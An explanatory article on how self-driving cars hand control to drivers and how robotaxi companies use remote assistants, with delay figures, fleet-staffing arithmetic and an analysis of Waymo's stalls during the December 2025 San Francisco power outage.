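Whether the driver can see better than the car depends on why perception failed. A driver behind a clean windscreen can easily take over from a camera with mud on its lens, or from a network that doesn't recognise a wheelchair. In dense fog, the driver may see no farther than the camera and will be taking over a car that is already going too fast. The software should slow the car before it hands over.

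False alarms make handovers harder. With the monitor from the earlier example, a driver would get about ten needless requests for each real one, most of them on a clear road. A driver who learns to dismiss these requests will be less prepared to take over when one is real.

Takeover requests therefore suit problems the car can predict, such as the end of the mapped road or a fog bank in the weather report, but they come too late for a missed obstacle.

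### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so its operator employs people who can help from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how they do this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, as a dispatcher does for a human driver. The other companies described much the same process:

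1. The software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. The vehicle stops or carries on slowly.
2. It sends camera images and often a proposed plan.
3. A remote agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The software checks the answer against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.

According to Waymo's letter, remote agents answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests itself before the answer arrives. The agents do not watch vehicles between requests. Remote assistance therefore can't catch a silent failure, such as an overlooked cyclist, because the vehicle doesn't send a request about something it hasn't detected.

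Unlike other operators, Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, the car takes about 17 seconds to move 15 m. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

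### Delay, lost connections and wrong answers

The table shows the one-way delays that the companies disclosed, mostly as reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not published |
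| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The senator's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The companies reply that their agents don't have to prevent collisions. They are right about advice to a stationary vehicle, since the agent needs several seconds to study the scene and another quarter of a second hardly matters. But a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 25 m in 5 seconds, so the vehicle has to check the agent's answer against new sensor data. The delay matters directly in remote driving, because a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 m in 300 ms. Tesla, the only company that allows remote driving, published no figure for its delay.

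Most of the companies say their vehicles pull over or stop by themselves if the connection fails. That is a sound plan unless the vehicle requested help because its perception was unreliable.

Zoox's remote staff see what the driving software sees, which helps them understand its request for help. But they can only correct mistakes of interpretation, such as a misread sign. If fog or a dirty lens hides a pedestrian from the software, the staff can't see the pedestrian either.

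The agent can also be wrong. All seven companies say that their software would reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey disputes this, citing an NTSB finding that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can check whether a suggested path is free of obstacles, and the path past the bus may well have been clear. It has much less basis for checking a fact that it requested because its own perception was uncertain. For such questions, a second agent or a rule that the car stays put while any evidence of a stop sign remains would be a better safeguard than the software's own check.

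### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of agents who are busy at any moment is

busy agents = requests per hour × hours per request

If each of 1,000 vehicles requests help once every five hours, the fleet makes 200 requests an hour. At one minute each, these requests keep an average of 3.3 operators busy. Four operators would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and sometimes pile up. The standard queueing formula for random arrivals and varying call lengths gives an average wait of about a minute with four operators, 12 seconds with five and 1 second with seven.

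False alarms add to the load. If every vehicle's monitor raises one false alarm every 10 hours and each alarm leads to a request, the fleet makes 100 more requests an hour.

If a citywide event multiplies the original requests by 20, the fleet makes 4,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 67 agents busy. Seven agents can answer only 420. If every vehicle has to wait for its answer, about 770 of the 1,000 are standing still after half an hour. The number eventually reaches nearly 900, and each vehicle waits about two hours for a team that normally answers within a second or so, even though every agent is working at full speed.

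Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this formula, because all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now, but these percentages don't show how often the interactions occur. Waymo disclosed its staffing, which Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports as about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 vehicles. That is more than three times as many agents per vehicle as in the example with seven agents.

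### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

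The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. (Some may have stalled more than once, since 1,500 would be about half of Waymo's fleet.) People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

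A backlog like this is consistent with the arithmetic, but the published numbers don't fully explain it. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, spread over six hours, they would have kept about 19 agents busy, far fewer than the 70 Waymo reported two months later. Either the requests were much more concentrated in time, or the answers took longer, or few agents were free. If each answer took five minutes in the gridlock, the same requests would have needed about 97 agents. Waymo also assigns each request only to agents with the right certification, and its staff had other cities to serve. The 7,000 crossings also exclude cars that requested help but never got across. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of agents to vehicles or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

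The formula also treats requests as independent, but those in San Francisco were not. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who handles one car at a time may approve a path that another waiting robotaxi will soon block. Each stalled car can then lead to further requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it showed remote operations need to be regulated. Koopman's description is fair to the driving, because the cars could evidently cross dark intersections.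 But the rule that made them ask for confirmation was also part of the design, and testing a whole fleet in a simulated outage could have revealed the problem.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce requests. It now sends its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This gives up some of the human checking that Waymo had introduced out of caution, and it is safe only if the cars handle those intersections well enough without it. Waymo also told the city that it now sorts operational problems by priority. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when the staff are overloaded, though this does little for vehicles already stuck in traffic.

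None of these measures would be enough if fog blinded the cameras of a whole fleet at once. The cars in San Francisco needed permission to do something they could already do, but cars in fog would not be able to see well enough to proceed. The agents would see the same grey images, so each car would have to reach a safe stop before anyone answered.
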